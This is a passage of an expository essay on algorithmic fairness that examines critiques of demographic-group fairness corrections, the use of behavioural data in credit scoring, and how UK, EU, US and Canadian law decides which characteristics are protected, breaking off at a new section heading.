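IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free software toolkit, offers all three kinds of correction and several metrics, and shows how much each correction improves each metric. A user can choose a metric, try the corrections in turn and keep whichever works best. The sensitive attribute A stays as it was in the original dataset, and the procedure has no step for asking whether its groups make sense.

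### What the corrections miss

John-Mathews and colleagues see several limits to this approach, including that broad categories represent people crudely. The sociologist Andrew Abbott criticised what he called "general linear reality", the assumption that social life consists of fixed entities whose variables have the same effects everywhere. Being a woman may affect an application to an engineering firm quite differently from an application to a nursing home, and differently again for a migrant, but a single column for sex doesn't record these differences. Another limit is that correcting the output doesn't change the conditions that produced the data. For example, a team of data scientists who are nearly all men can equalise a hiring model's results for women without changing the make-up of their own team.

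Another limit is that the benefits of a correction may go to the best-off members of the disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Half the women have secure jobs, and they receive 35 of the 40 approvals. To match the men's approval rate, the lender approves the ten highest-scoring women it had refused, nine of whom have secure jobs.

| | Women with secure jobs | Women with insecure jobs | Gap among women |
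|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 35 of 50 (70%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 60 points |
| After correction | 44 of 50 (88%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 76 points |

The gap between men and women has closed, but the gap among women has grown by 16 points. No woman is worse off in this example, so how bad the result is depends on how much one minds inequality within the group. The objection also relies on a category, job security. An auditor who took it seriously could add a column for job security and test again, which would still be the realist approach, only with finer groups.

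The last limit that John-Mathews and colleagues list is a loss of accuracy. Place of residence is a common proxy for race, but it may also carry information about skills, so removing it may make a recruiter's model worse at finding good employees. They conclude that companies will rarely make such corrections unless something requires them to.

However, the amount of accuracy lost by making a model fairer varies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites research on public policy that found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Some of the measured loss may also not be real. If managers gave women lower ratings than men for the same work, a model that correctly departs from those ratings will be scored as less accurate, because its accuracy is measured against them.

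Narayanan (2025) makes a more damaging objection in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* He argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, because the outcome depends so much on the organisation that uses it. For instance, judges may ignore a risk score, or follow it for some defendants and not others. If Narayanan is right, a test of the algorithm alone would be inadequate even with better categories.

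### The radical response

If broad categories are too crude, one possible remedy is to record much more about each person. John-Mathews and colleagues call this the radical response and illustrate it with two credit datasets.

The older dataset, German credit, describes 1,000 past applicants with 20 variables, such as sex, credit history and the purpose of the loan. The lender rated 700 of them good credit risks and 300 bad. Most variables have only a few possible values. Employment, for example, ranges from unemployed to highly qualified. A reader can form an opinion about why each variable might matter.

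The newer data come from a Chinese lending platform that Lu, Zhang and Li studied in 2019. They include the time, product, price and recipient of each online order, call histories, detailed use of phone apps, GPS tracks, and social media posts with their followers and "likes". No one has summarised these traces into categories. In *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, a follow-up by two of the three authors, John-Mathews and Cardon (2023) observe that the platform collects all this but cannot explain how any particular item relates to a person's ability to repay.

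A serious argument for collecting such data is that it helps lenders tell poorer applicants apart. A lender that knows almost nothing about these applicants gives most of them the same middling score and refuses many who would have repaid. Lu and colleagues found that phone and location data improved fairness towards applicants with lower incomes and less education.

The finding also shows that the radical response still depends on the realist one. "Lower income" and "less education" are ordinary statistical categories, and without them nobody could have shown that the new data were fairer. Fair representation, a technique that John-Mathews and colleagues also count as radical, depends on such categories too. One version trains a neural network to predict the outcome and a second network to predict each person's race or sex from the first one's internal calculations, until the second can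 no longer do so. Training the second network requires the correct race or sex labels, which come from column A.

The three authors distrust this response mainly because it makes models hard to criticise. With the German data, critics can lay out and dispute the designer's hypotheses about good borrowers. When a model uses thousands of behavioural traces, this hypothesis space is replaced by what they call a statistical space, the patterns inside the trained model, which even its designers struggle to interpret. John-Mathews and Cardon add that a test without categories "loses its reference population". A migrant whom a lender refuses can point to the gap between its approval rates for migrants and for the native-born, but someone refused because their shopping and travel resembled those of past defaulters belongs to no group with a published approval rate.

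They connect this with what Boltanski calls managerial or complex domination, in which people in charge keep control by constantly changing the tests. Boltanski describes how French employers in the 1980s replaced the word "worker" with "operator" and rewrote job definitions to stress communication skills. Managers could then apply the new requirements case by case, and no single decision looked like a policy that anyone could oppose. Experts justify such changes by appealing to necessity and science. In the same way, a lender can answer a complaint about its variables by adding a thousand more and saying the model now captures the applicant's life as it really is.

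The authors argue that this claim mistakes reality for the world. A GPS track exists because a company built a sensor, chose what to store and left out the rest. In insurance, machine learning is taking over the choice of variables from actuaries, and Barry and Charpentier draw the related conclusion that removing a human's subjective judgement does not necessarily remove bias.

The worry about criticism is sound but overstated. ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates without taking the software apart, though John-Mathews and colleagues write as if nobody could guarantee fairness between groups without interpreting the inside of the model. An auditor could do the same with a phone-data model if someone had recorded the borrowers' race. Opacity does prevent auditors from explaining the gap, and it takes away much of an individual's chance to show that a particular refusal was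 wrong.

### A space for criticism alongside the algorithm

John-Mathews and colleagues propose an "ad hoc critical space", a four-step procedure in which designers, users, ethicists and others examine a model together and work out which groups matter. They don't want to go back to a few rigid categories. Their example is a hiring algorithm that uses videos of job interviews and records of what candidates buy to predict who will have the best evaluation two years after being hired.

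1. **Break down the objective.** The participants ask what a "good" candidate is and who decided. Hard-working, pleasant and competent are different qualities, and a model could reach a high score by way of any of them.
2. **Experiment with the inputs.** Analysts alter a candidate's recorded purchases, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the decision changes. Each trial gives a partial view of how the model behaves.
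3. **Look for stable patterns.** After many trials, they may notice that the model selects too many people who smile during the interview, and that those who smile and also buy impulsively turn out to be poor employees. "Smiling candidates who buy impulsively" is now a category, though no census or employer had ever used it.
4. **Decide what the pattern means.** The participants debate whether such a category should count in hiring at all. They may survey the people in it to find out their age, sex or background, and bring in outside auditors or an ethics committee.

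The procedure is attractive because it lets new groups emerge from the data and then gives them names that people can argue about. The fourth step reintroduces official categories as a check. Suppose the survey finds that most of the smiling impulsive buyers are women under 30. A rule against them would then look like familiar sex and age discrimination, which nobody could have seen from the videos and receipts alone.

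The example has two weaknesses. First, changing inputs shows how the model responds, but not how real people perform at work. To learn that, the company needs evaluations of employees it has already hired, and it has none for the candidates it turned away. Second, the participants find a mistake about whom to hire before they find an injustice. The algorithm favours people who smile, so if it wrongs anyone, it probably wrongs those who don't, such as candidates with facial paralysis or from places where people smile less at strangers. The procedure might lead the participants to that group, but none of its four steps directs them to look for it.

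The article deliberately offers rules for the discussion rather than a list of properties that a legitimate category must have, so it doesn't tell participants what to conclude. It concedes that this approach may be too flexible. A company that chose the participants could steer the outcome. The article describes itself as mainly speculative and assumes that researchers will develop good tools for seeing inside neural networks. The team was then building a prototype, the AI Autopsy Platform, for dissecting systems after ethical incidents. John-Mathews and Cardon's follow-up develops the diagnosis further but reports no trial of the remedy.

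### How well the thesis holds up

The best argument for realism is that shared categories allow people to contest decisions. One refused loan proves little, because an applicant may suspect prejudice even when the lender had good reasons to refuse. To turn that suspicion into a public complaint, applicants have to show that their case is like others, and a category with an agreed meaning lets them do that. Boltanski and colleagues argue more generally that individual experiences become politically effective only when people construct equivalences between them. John-Mathews and colleagues accept this, so they want to build new categories rather than abandon categories altogether.

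Boltanski also warns against equivalences that are too large. His example is the French Communist Party, which for decades was so afraid of dividing the working class that it made every effort to ignore what was specific to women's position. A category can be official, widely understood and useful for many complaints, and still leave some of the people it covers unable to recognise their own experience in it. This counts against treating any existing list as final, though not against using lists at all.

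Shared categories may also help fewer people than the argument assumes. John-Mathews and colleagues themselves cite a 2020 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that people struggled to understand and apply even demographic parity. Affected people will often need a journalist, lawyer or campaign group to make the comparison for them. The comparison also requires demographic data, which Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* notes are often unavailable.

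The claim that institutions supply the categories has less support. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that in fairness papers, terms such as "protected categories" mostly refer to whichever variables in the dataset the metrics apply to. Abdu and colleagues found that researchers often pick or merge groups for technical convenience. Neither the Broward County sheriff's office nor the American census uses the merged category "non-white", for example.

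A defender of the thesis could count unofficial institutions too, since John-Mathews and colleagues speak of "institutions or quasi-institutions". A benchmark that researchers have reused for years might then qualify, but so would almost any column with a name, and calling fairness work realist would mean little more than that it uses columns. It is easier to support the narrower claim that fairness engineers usually accept groups that someone fixed before the test began. Some of those groups have meanings that their members share and can appeal to. That is much harder to argue for "non-white", which was coded as 1 to suit an algorithm, than for "migrant" or "woman".

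## Which characteristics the law protects, and how it adds new ones

An auditor can use discrimination laws to decide which groups to compare. These laws name the traits that employers, lenders and public bodies may not hold against people, and many fairness papers appeal to them when choosing A. But there is no single list. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined the law from the perspective of developers who have to build a system. They found broad principles at the top, narrow laws for particular fields below, and no clear answer about which traits count in a given case.

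### Closed lists and open lists

A closed list names every protected characteristic, and courts cannot add to it. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Regoli and colleagues describe it as a rare law that covers all its characteristics in one framework. Not all nine apply in every setting. The law protects marriage and civil partnership when an employer hires, but not when a bank provides a service, and a service provider may treat children differently because of their age.

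An open list only gives examples, so a court can recognise a trait that the drafters never thought of. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, social origin, genetic features, language, property, disability or age, among others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, ends its list with "other status".

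Open lists mostly bind governments. The EU Charter applies to EU institutions and member states, but not directly to private companies, as Regoli and colleagues point out. Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for family life, so it is little use to someone whose bank refuses a car loan. The rules that companies must follow usually have closed lists, which is reasonable because an employer needs to know in advance what the law forbids. As a result, the broadest lists often don't cover the model an auditor has to test.

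Courts occasionally use a law with an open list of protected characteristics to add to a law with a closed one. In *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998), a college had dismissed a laboratory coordinator for being gay, and the closed list in Alberta's human rights law did not include sexual orientation. Canada's Supreme Court held that the omission breached the open-ended equality guarantee in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and it read sexual orientation into the provincial law.

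The EU turns its principles into closed lists through four main directives, which each member state must write into its own law.

| Directive | Characteristics | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality (2000) | Race and ethnic origin | Employment, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services |
| Employment (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment |
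| Gender Access (2004) | Gender | Goods and services |
| Gender Equality (2006) | Gender | Employment |

Because a loan is a service, these directives forbid lenders to discriminate by race or gender. They forbid employers, but not lenders, to discriminate by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. National laws often extend these protections to lending. In 2008 the European Commission proposed doing so across the EU, but the proposal needs the agreement of every member state and was still blocked in 2025.

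A revised directive on consumer credit forbids discrimination in the conditions for credit on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. The EU adopted the directive, which Regoli and colleagues discuss as a proposal, in October 2023, and national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The adopted text allows different terms where objective criteria justify them. Without this exception, the ban would change lending drastically, because Article 21 includes property, and lenders routinely treat people with property differently. The directive's effect therefore depends largely on which criteria courts accept as objective.

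### How the American list changes between a job and a loan

American federal law has no general list either. Congress wrote separate statutes for employment, credit and housing, then added laws for particular traits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin at work. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers those five as well as marital status and age, and a separate clause protects people whose income comes from public assistance.

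| Characteristic | Federal employment law | Federal credit law |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes | Yes |
| Age | From 40 upwards | All adults |
| Marital status | No | Yes |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Not in the credit statute (housing law covers mortgages) |

A divorced 35-year-old woman who uses a wheelchair and lives partly on public assistance has different federal protections when she applies for a job than when she applies for a credit card. In hiring, federal law protects her on the basis of sex and disability, but not her age, marital status or benefits. The credit statute covers all three of those but does not mention disability. State laws may add more protections. An auditor who tested a hiring model and then reused the same attributes on a credit model would leave out at least two that the credit statute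 lists.

Auditors can take their starting list of attributes from a statute, but only once they know which country and what kind of decision the model is for. This is easy to forget with benchmark datasets, because researchers use the same few columns for every task.

### How American judges identify a "suspect class"

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution requires governments to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, but it doesn't list any protected groups. Almost every law treats some people differently, so judges need a way to decide which distinctions to examine closely. Most laws get only "rational basis" review, which means judges uphold them if they are a rational means to a legitimate end. If a law classifies people by sex, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective.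 Judges apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, which requires an even closer fit between the classification and its objective.

A group whose treatment triggers more than rational-basis review is often called a suspect class. Justice Amy Coney Barrett set out the usual factors in her concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Judges ask whether the members share "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics" that make them a discrete group, whether they have historically faced discrimination, and whether they are a minority or politically powerless. Judges also consider whether the trait is relevant to a person's abilities or to something the state may legitimately regulate, and they have no formula for combining the answers.

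Three refusals show how demanding the test is. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), parents in a poor part of Texas challenged a system that funded schools largely from local property taxes, which gave districts with valuable property more to spend. The Supreme Court declined to treat poor people as a suspect class, and called the group the parents wanted protected "large, diverse, and amorphous". Part of the difficulty was measurement. Poor families and families in districts with a small tax base are not the same group, and the parents had not shown that the system singled out either group in the way their claim required. An analyst who wants to record "poor" in column A has a similar problem, and must also choose an income threshold.

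*Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) concerned a rule that made state police officers retire at 50, whatever their health. The Court said that older people had not suffered a history of purposeful mistreatment comparable to that of racial minorities, and that everyone who lives long enough grows old. Voters who expect to be old one day have a selfish reason to object to laws that treat old people badly, while white voters have no such reason to object to laws that harm Black people.

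In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to make people with intellectual disabilities a suspect class, even though they cannot change their condition and had certainly suffered mistreatment. The Court reasoned that the disability was relevant to many things states properly regulate, that recent protective laws showed legislators were responding to the group's needs, and that accepting this group would make it difficult to refuse others. It nevertheless struck down the Texas city's requirement of a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the requirement rested on prejudice and had no rational basis.

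The second reason is odd. If protective laws are evidence that a group has political power, a group that persuades a legislature to help it weakens its own claim in court. By the same logic, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would weaken the claims of Black Americans.

Barrett writes that, as far as she can tell, the Court has never accepted a new suspect class under this test. Race and sex had their status on other grounds, or before the test took its present form. This matters to anyone in machine learning who hopes to use the four factors to choose sensitive attributes, because the judges who devised the test have mostly used it to reject new classes.

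Congress has protected more characteristics than the Court has. It protected older workers in 1967, nine years before *Murgia*, and passed a broad disability law in 1990, five years after *Cleburne*. It has done less about discrimination based on poverty, and the credit statute's clause on public assistance is one of the few federal rules that come close to prohibiting it. An auditor who skipped age or disability because judges had refused them special status would therefore misread the law that applies to private companies.

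### Whose discrimination counts as history

Barrett would make the test stricter by counting only a history of discrimination by law, not private prejudice. She reasons that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, and that courts should presume state officials act lawfully unless a record of hostile legislation gives cause for doubt. She adds that judges can read old statutes but have no good way to decide whether the total amount of private prejudice passes some threshold. She would also tie political powerlessness to laws that leave people "altogether unable to protect themselves in the political process", for example by denying them the vote.

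In *Deconstructing Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence*, Khalilzadeh (2026) calls this definition of powerlessness a radical departure from earlier cases and warns that it threatens groups whose status has long been secure. The worry has some force, since women had been voting for half a century when the Court began to scrutinise sex discrimination in the 1970s. Barrett's answer is that women faced a long history of legal exclusion, including the denial of the vote until 1920. But this answer works only if past powerlessness is enough, and in that case the powerlessness requirement adds little to the history of legal discrimination that she already requires.

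Her rule is easier to apply than the alternatives, and it may suit a judge reviewing a statute. It would be a bad rule for an auditor, because a test of a bank's lending model is meant to detect private discrimination. A group that landlords and employers have mistreated for decades may have no hostile statute to cite.

*Skrmetti's Mistake*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that deciding at the outset which groups to protect more than others itself violates equal protection. The argument has some appeal because the Equal Protection Clause names no groups. Courts could stop asking first whether a group qualifies for special protection and instead demand a better justification for every distinction. The idea is less helpful for fairness testing, because someone has to choose the groups before a metric can compare them.

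### Canada's test and the cost of changing

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter lists grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but introduces them with "in particular", so courts can add "analogous grounds". Under the leading test, from *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), an analogous ground is a personal characteristic that people either cannot change or can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. In that case, members of a First Nations band who lived off its reserve challenged a rule in the federal Indian Act that allowed only members living on the reserve to vote in band elections. The Supreme Court of Canada held that living off the reserve was an analogous ground for band members.

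Residence is a less obvious ground for protection than race or sex, but the Court distinguished band members' residence on or off the reserve from an ordinary decision to move house. Where band members live affects their ties to land, family and community, and many had left because the reserve had too little housing or work. Once the Court recognises an analogous ground, it stays recognised for later cases.

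Religion shows why it matters how much people would lose by changing a trait. People can convert, so a strict test of immutability would exclude religion, yet all the legal sources that Simson and colleagues compared protect it. The Canadian test easily covers religion. Barrett's version of the American test would cover it less easily, because she asks, among other things, whether a trait is definitely ascertainable at birth. Khalilzadeh argues, however, that American courts had moved towards the broader view, under which a trait also counts as immutable if it is central to personhood and people should not have to change it.

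The Canadian test also has a weakness, because judges must decide what is central to someone's identity. Canadian courts have generally not accepted poverty as an analogous ground, even though people usually cannot choose to stop being poor.

### Obesity, illness and combined grounds in EU law

EU judges have less freedom, because the directives have closed lists. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, goes through a series of cases in which the EU's Court of Justice declined to add to them. The best known is *Kaltoft* (2014). A Danish municipality had dismissed Karsten Kaltoft, a childminder, and he believed that his weight was the reason. The Court held that obesity as such is not a protected ground. It can count as a disability if it limits a person's working life for a long time, but then the law protects the disability. (Wachter writes that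 the Court denied Kaltoft this route too. In fact it left the question to the Danish court.)

The distinction has odd results. An employer may have to justify rejecting a fat applicant because he can't climb stairs, but may not have to justify rejecting, out of distaste, an equally fat applicant who climbs them easily. The second applicant seems to have at least as good a complaint.

The Court had already refused in *Chacón Navas* (2006) to treat sickness as a new ground or as the same thing as disability. *Parris* (2016) concerned a combination of two existing grounds. A pension scheme at Trinity College Dublin paid a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. David Parris, who was gay, had passed 60 before the law allowed him to do either. A younger gay employee could still meet the condition, and so could a straight employee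 of Parris's age, so the rule made the pension impossible only for people who were both gay and above a certain age. The Court held that age and sexual orientation could not combine into a new category where neither ground on its own established discrimination.

An auditor who tests for age and sexual orientation separately can make the same mistake without noticing, because a model may pass both tests and still exclude nearly everyone in Parris's position.

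### What "sex" means, and whether transgender status is a ground

Courts can also widen or narrow protection by interpreting the words already on the list. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court decided what "man", "woman" and "sex" mean in the Equality Act. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of 'sex' under the Equality Act* (2025), the judges held that the words refer to biological sex, meaning a person's sex at birth. A gender recognition certificate, which can change a trans person's legal sex for other purposes, does not change their sex under the Act.

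Trans people are still protected under a separate characteristic, gender reassignment. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules that meaning of 'man' and 'woman' in Equality Act* says they can also still bring some sex discrimination claims. It reports that the judges thought any other reading of "man" and "woman" would make the legislation incoherent and impracticable.

The ruling may make little difference to the gap that a fairness test measures between men and women. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who describe themselves as women, 5 of whom are trans women, and approves 500. If it refused all 5 trans women, excluding them would raise the women's approval rate from 50 to about 50.3 per cent. Refusing every trans woman would be a serious matter, but an analysis by sex would hide it under either definition of sex. The lender would need a separate attribute for gender reassignment, and even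 then it could conclude little from 5 people.

The main US employment discrimination statute does not list sexual orientation or gender identity as protected characteristics. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the existing ground of "sex" protects gay and transgender employees, so it did not need to add a new ground. The Court changed one fact at a time to see whether the outcome changed. If an employer dismisses a man because he is attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is one of the causes of the dismissal. The same reasoning applies when an employer dismisses someone for being transgender.

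The Supreme Court has not extended *Bostock*'s reasoning to the Constitution. *Skrmetti* challenged a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can result when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. The majority held that the law classifies patients by age and medical use, not by sex or transgender status, so rational-basis review was enough. It left open whether transgender people are a suspect class and whether *Bostock* applies beyond employment law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held that transgender people are not a suspect class, reasoning that the trait is not fixed at birth and the group is too varied. Justice Samuel Alito also concluded that they are not a suspect class.

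A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), decided on 30 June, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that reserve girls' and women's school teams for biological females and so exclude transgender girls. The majority treated these as sex classifications, found that they passed intermediate scrutiny, and said it did not need to decide which standard governs transgender classifications. As an example of such a classification, it gave a mixed team that barred all transgender students. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes*, reports that five justices joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, and that one of them, Thomas, wrote separately that transgender status is not a suspect class.

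B. P. J., a transgender girl, had taken puberty blockers and said she therefore had no male athletic advantage. The Court's majority replied that a generalisation about the sexes can be lawful even if it is wrong about some individuals, so long as it fits well enough overall and does not fail for an especially large subgroup. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, would have sent the case back for a finding on whether the generalisation was true of girls like B. P. J. A developer whose model is accurate for women in general but wrong about a small subgroup of them faces much the same disagreement over whether overall accuracy is enough. The Court stressed how unusual sport is, however, and said that in employment and education the Constitution often requires the government to ignore sex altogether.

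### Protection that runs in both directions

American law protects race and sex symmetrically, so a white employee can sue for racial discrimination and a man can sue for sex discrimination. Two of the Supreme Court's landmark sex discrimination cases, which Alito cites in *Skrmetti*, involved discrimination against men. *Craig v. Boren* (1976) was about a law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, and *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982) was about a nursing school that admitted only women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected a rule, used by some lower courts, that required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs.

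Many fairness papers assume instead that one side is disadvantaged. They code A = 1 for a "privileged" group and A = 0 for an "unprivileged" one, and some software asks the user to specify which is which. A common test divides the unprivileged group's approval rate by the privileged group's and requires a result of at least 0.8. If a lender approves 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and the analyst has labelled women unprivileged, the ratio is 1.5 and the model passes. If the labels are swapped, the ratio is 0.67 and the model fails. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. That rule avoids the problem by comparing every group with whichever has the highest rate.

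Symmetry also limits how a developer may repair a model. If a lender closed a gap by setting cut-offs of 620 for men and 600 for women, it would refuse a man with a score of 610 and approve a woman with the same score solely because of their sex. This would very probably violate the credit statute. For employment, Congress expressly banned different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in 1991.

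The law protects some characteristics mainly in one direction. Federal employment law protects workers over 40 from employers who prefer younger ones, but lets employers prefer older workers. The credit statute lets lenders favour elderly applicants, and British law allows an employer to treat disabled people better than others. Researchers' habit of naming one group as disadvantaged therefore fits the law on age at work and on disability fairly well. It fits American law on race and sex badly, though researchers use it most for those attributes. They may have good moral reasons for doing so, but those reasons don't come from the American statutes.

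### Groups that no statute names

All these laws and tests depend on people being able to recognise the group in question. Wachter asks what happens when an algorithm creates its own groups. Some are easy to understand but have no legal protection, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers or "sad teens". Others have no everyday description, because a model has defined them by mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture.

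Her examples are realistic. Dutch insurers have charged more for flats with certain combinations of number and letter, such as 4A. Lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters on a form. Job applicants who used the Chrome browser did better than those who used the browser that came with their computer.

Wachter finds that the usual reasons for protecting people mostly don't apply to such groups. Owning a dog is neither immutable nor a fundamental choice like religion, and dog owners have no history of oppression. Judges have also treated a trait's irrelevance to ability as a sign that decisions based on it are suspect, but this criterion doesn't help such groups either because, as she puts it, "AI can make everything relevant." A machine learning model will find correlations in unexpected places, perhaps between liking the colour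 green and repaying a loan.

Wachter sets aside cases in which an algorithm's group stands in for a protected one, since existing law already deals with those. But many features carry a little information about race or sex, so groups with no link at all to a protected characteristic may be rarer than she supposes. Most single parents are women, for instance, so a lender that penalised single parents could face a claim of indirect sex discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The link must still be strong enough to prove in court, and applicants cannot prove it if they cannot find out which group they belong to.

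### Artificial immutability

Wachter argues that algorithms can make a trait unchangeable in practice even if it isn't naturally fixed. She calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it.

- **Opacity:** people do not know what the criteria are or which group they are in.
- **Vagueness:** a bank discloses that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour or how much.
- **Instability:** the model changes as it learns, so advice that was right last year may be wrong now.
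- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system measures things like eye movement or heartbeat, which people hardly control and may not know it records.
- **Lack of a social concept:** nobody has a word for people who share a clicking pattern, so nobody can set out to leave the group or join it.

She links this to the purpose of discrimination law. Scholars disagree about that purpose, but most accept that the law should help people get education, work, credit and housing and plan their lives. A pupil who wants to go to university knows that grades matter and can study, but an applicant whose prospects depend on scrolling speed can't prepare in the same way. Decision criteria should therefore be stable, transparent, empirically coherent (with a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision) and ethically acceptable.

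Transparency alone is not enough. A candidate who learns that a video interview tracks her eyes still has little control over how they move, and does not know what movement would be ideal.

Wachter's remedy is a "right to reasonable inferences", which she and Brent Mittelstadt had developed earlier for data protection law. Before using a system for important decisions, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing conclusions about people, why those conclusions are relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, people could challenge an unreasonable inference. Wachter deliberately doesn't specify when using an artificially immutable trait is justified, which she thinks depends on the context.

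### Would the theory protect too much?

If artificial immutability were used to add groups to the list of protected characteristics, it would cover everyone whom an opaque model scores, including the people it approves, because they all belong to some group that they can neither see nor change. If a lender with such a model refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, all 4,000 could say that an artificially immutable trait had counted against them. A characteristic that everyone has to the same degree doesn't distinguish a group to protect. It also can't be used as the sensitive attribute (column A) in a dataset, because there is no other group to compare with.

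Many human decisions also meet Wachter's conditions. A candidate rejected for not being "a good fit" has been judged by an opaque, vague and unstable criterion, and if the interviewer disliked her nervous blinking, she was also judged on something involuntary. Wachter accepts some subjective judgement as a compromise between applicants and employers. The best reason for treating algorithms more strictly is probably scale, because a model that many employers buy may shut a candidate out of all their jobs, while an interviewer's whim affects only one.

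Some criteria that people cannot control are plainly worth using. A program that looks for tumours sorts patients by patterns of pixels that they cannot influence or understand, but they would be foolish to object if it were accurate. Lenders rely on past defaults, which nobody can undo. Wachter does not want to ban such criteria, and she accepts intelligence as a criterion for university admission. But her opening principle, that criteria should rest "solely" on what people can control, is much stronger than her conclusion, and her exceptions mostly determine which criteria are allowed.

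Control can also conflict with accuracy, because criteria that applicants can easily satisfy often stop predicting repayment once they are public. Suppose that applicants who use capital letters properly do repay more often, and that a lender announces this. Other applicants would soon start using capital letters properly too, and the signal would become worthless. Criteria that still predict well after publication tend to be hard to change, such as a long record of paying bills, or impossible to change.

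The theory is more persuasive as a general duty to give reasons. Dog owners then get no special status, and the lender has to explain why owning a dog should affect a loan. Wachter's remedy would work quite well for the Dutch flats. The rule is stable and easy to understand, so opacity isn't the problem. But moving house is a lot to ask of someone who wants cheaper insurance, and the insurer would have to show that the letter A has something to do with risk. If it could show only a correlation, a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

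That decision raises the old problem again, because the first two parts of the remedy require a judgment about whether data and inferences are "normatively acceptable", and the theory does not supply the norms. If a lender used accurate, stable and published criteria that excluded most poor people, Wachter's five sources of immutability would give little basis for objecting, and somebody would still have to decide whether poverty should count.

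Regoli and colleagues suggest a blunter alternative for delicate areas such as recruitment. Lawmakers could list the only features a system may use and accept any resulting gaps between groups. Applicants would know the criteria and could prepare, and nobody would be turned down for a job because of the browser they used. However, a permitted feature may reflect a great deal of past discrimination. If lenders were allowed to use income, for example, women's lower average earnings would affect the model's decisions, and lawmakers would have approved that result in advance.

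## Ethical reasons for protecting one characteristic and not another

Suppose an audit of a lending model finds five gaps in approval rates, each of 10 percentage points. The model approves Black applicants less often than white applicants, people over 65 less often than middle-aged people, fat people less often than thin people, poor people less often than rich people, and left-handed people less often than right-handed people. American credit law names race and age, so the lender's lawyers will worry about those two gaps. A lender that wanted to act ethically as well as legally would also need to know whether the other gaps matter, and why race and age matter.

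Sangiuliano's *Discrimination*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a deliberately minimal definition, on which discrimination means disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. This definition could cover all five gaps but leaves open whether any of them is wrong, and philosophers disagree about what has to be added to decide that.

### Traits that nobody chose

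Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others because of bad luck rather than their own choices. Nobody chooses their race, so a racial gap in lending looks unfair. The idea is attractive partly because it also explains why few people object when a reckless borrower pays more than a careful one.

Left-handedness is a difficulty for the view that a characteristic deserves protection because people don't choose it. People don't choose to be left-handed any more than they choose their race, so by this criterion a gap in outcomes between left-handed and right-handed people is as bad as a gap between racial groups. A left-handed applicant whom a lender refuses for no good reason does have a complaint, but few people would consider it as serious as a complaint of racial discrimination.

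Body weight and poverty are hard to judge by whether people chose them, because luck and choice both contribute. Genes and habits each explain a good deal of why some people are heavier than others. If choice were what mattered, fat people's claim to protection would weaken every time a better weight-loss drug came out, even if employers still despised anyone who didn't take it. A luck egalitarian also has to separate people born poor from people who gambled their money away. Income data alone can't be used to tell them apart, and making applicants prove that their poverty was not their fault would be humiliating. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has criticised luck egalitarianism as patronising on similar grounds.

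Religion is the standard test for any criterion based on choice, because the law protects it even though people can change it. A luck egalitarian can reply that a Muslim applicant chose her faith but not the lender's dislike of it. But a man who tattoos his face didn't choose other people's dislike either, so this reply would extend protection to nearly anything that anyone dislikes. One could also loosen the criterion, as Canadian courts did, to cover traits that are very hard to give up, but then the hardship matters more than the lack of choice.

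### Traits that shape life in many settings

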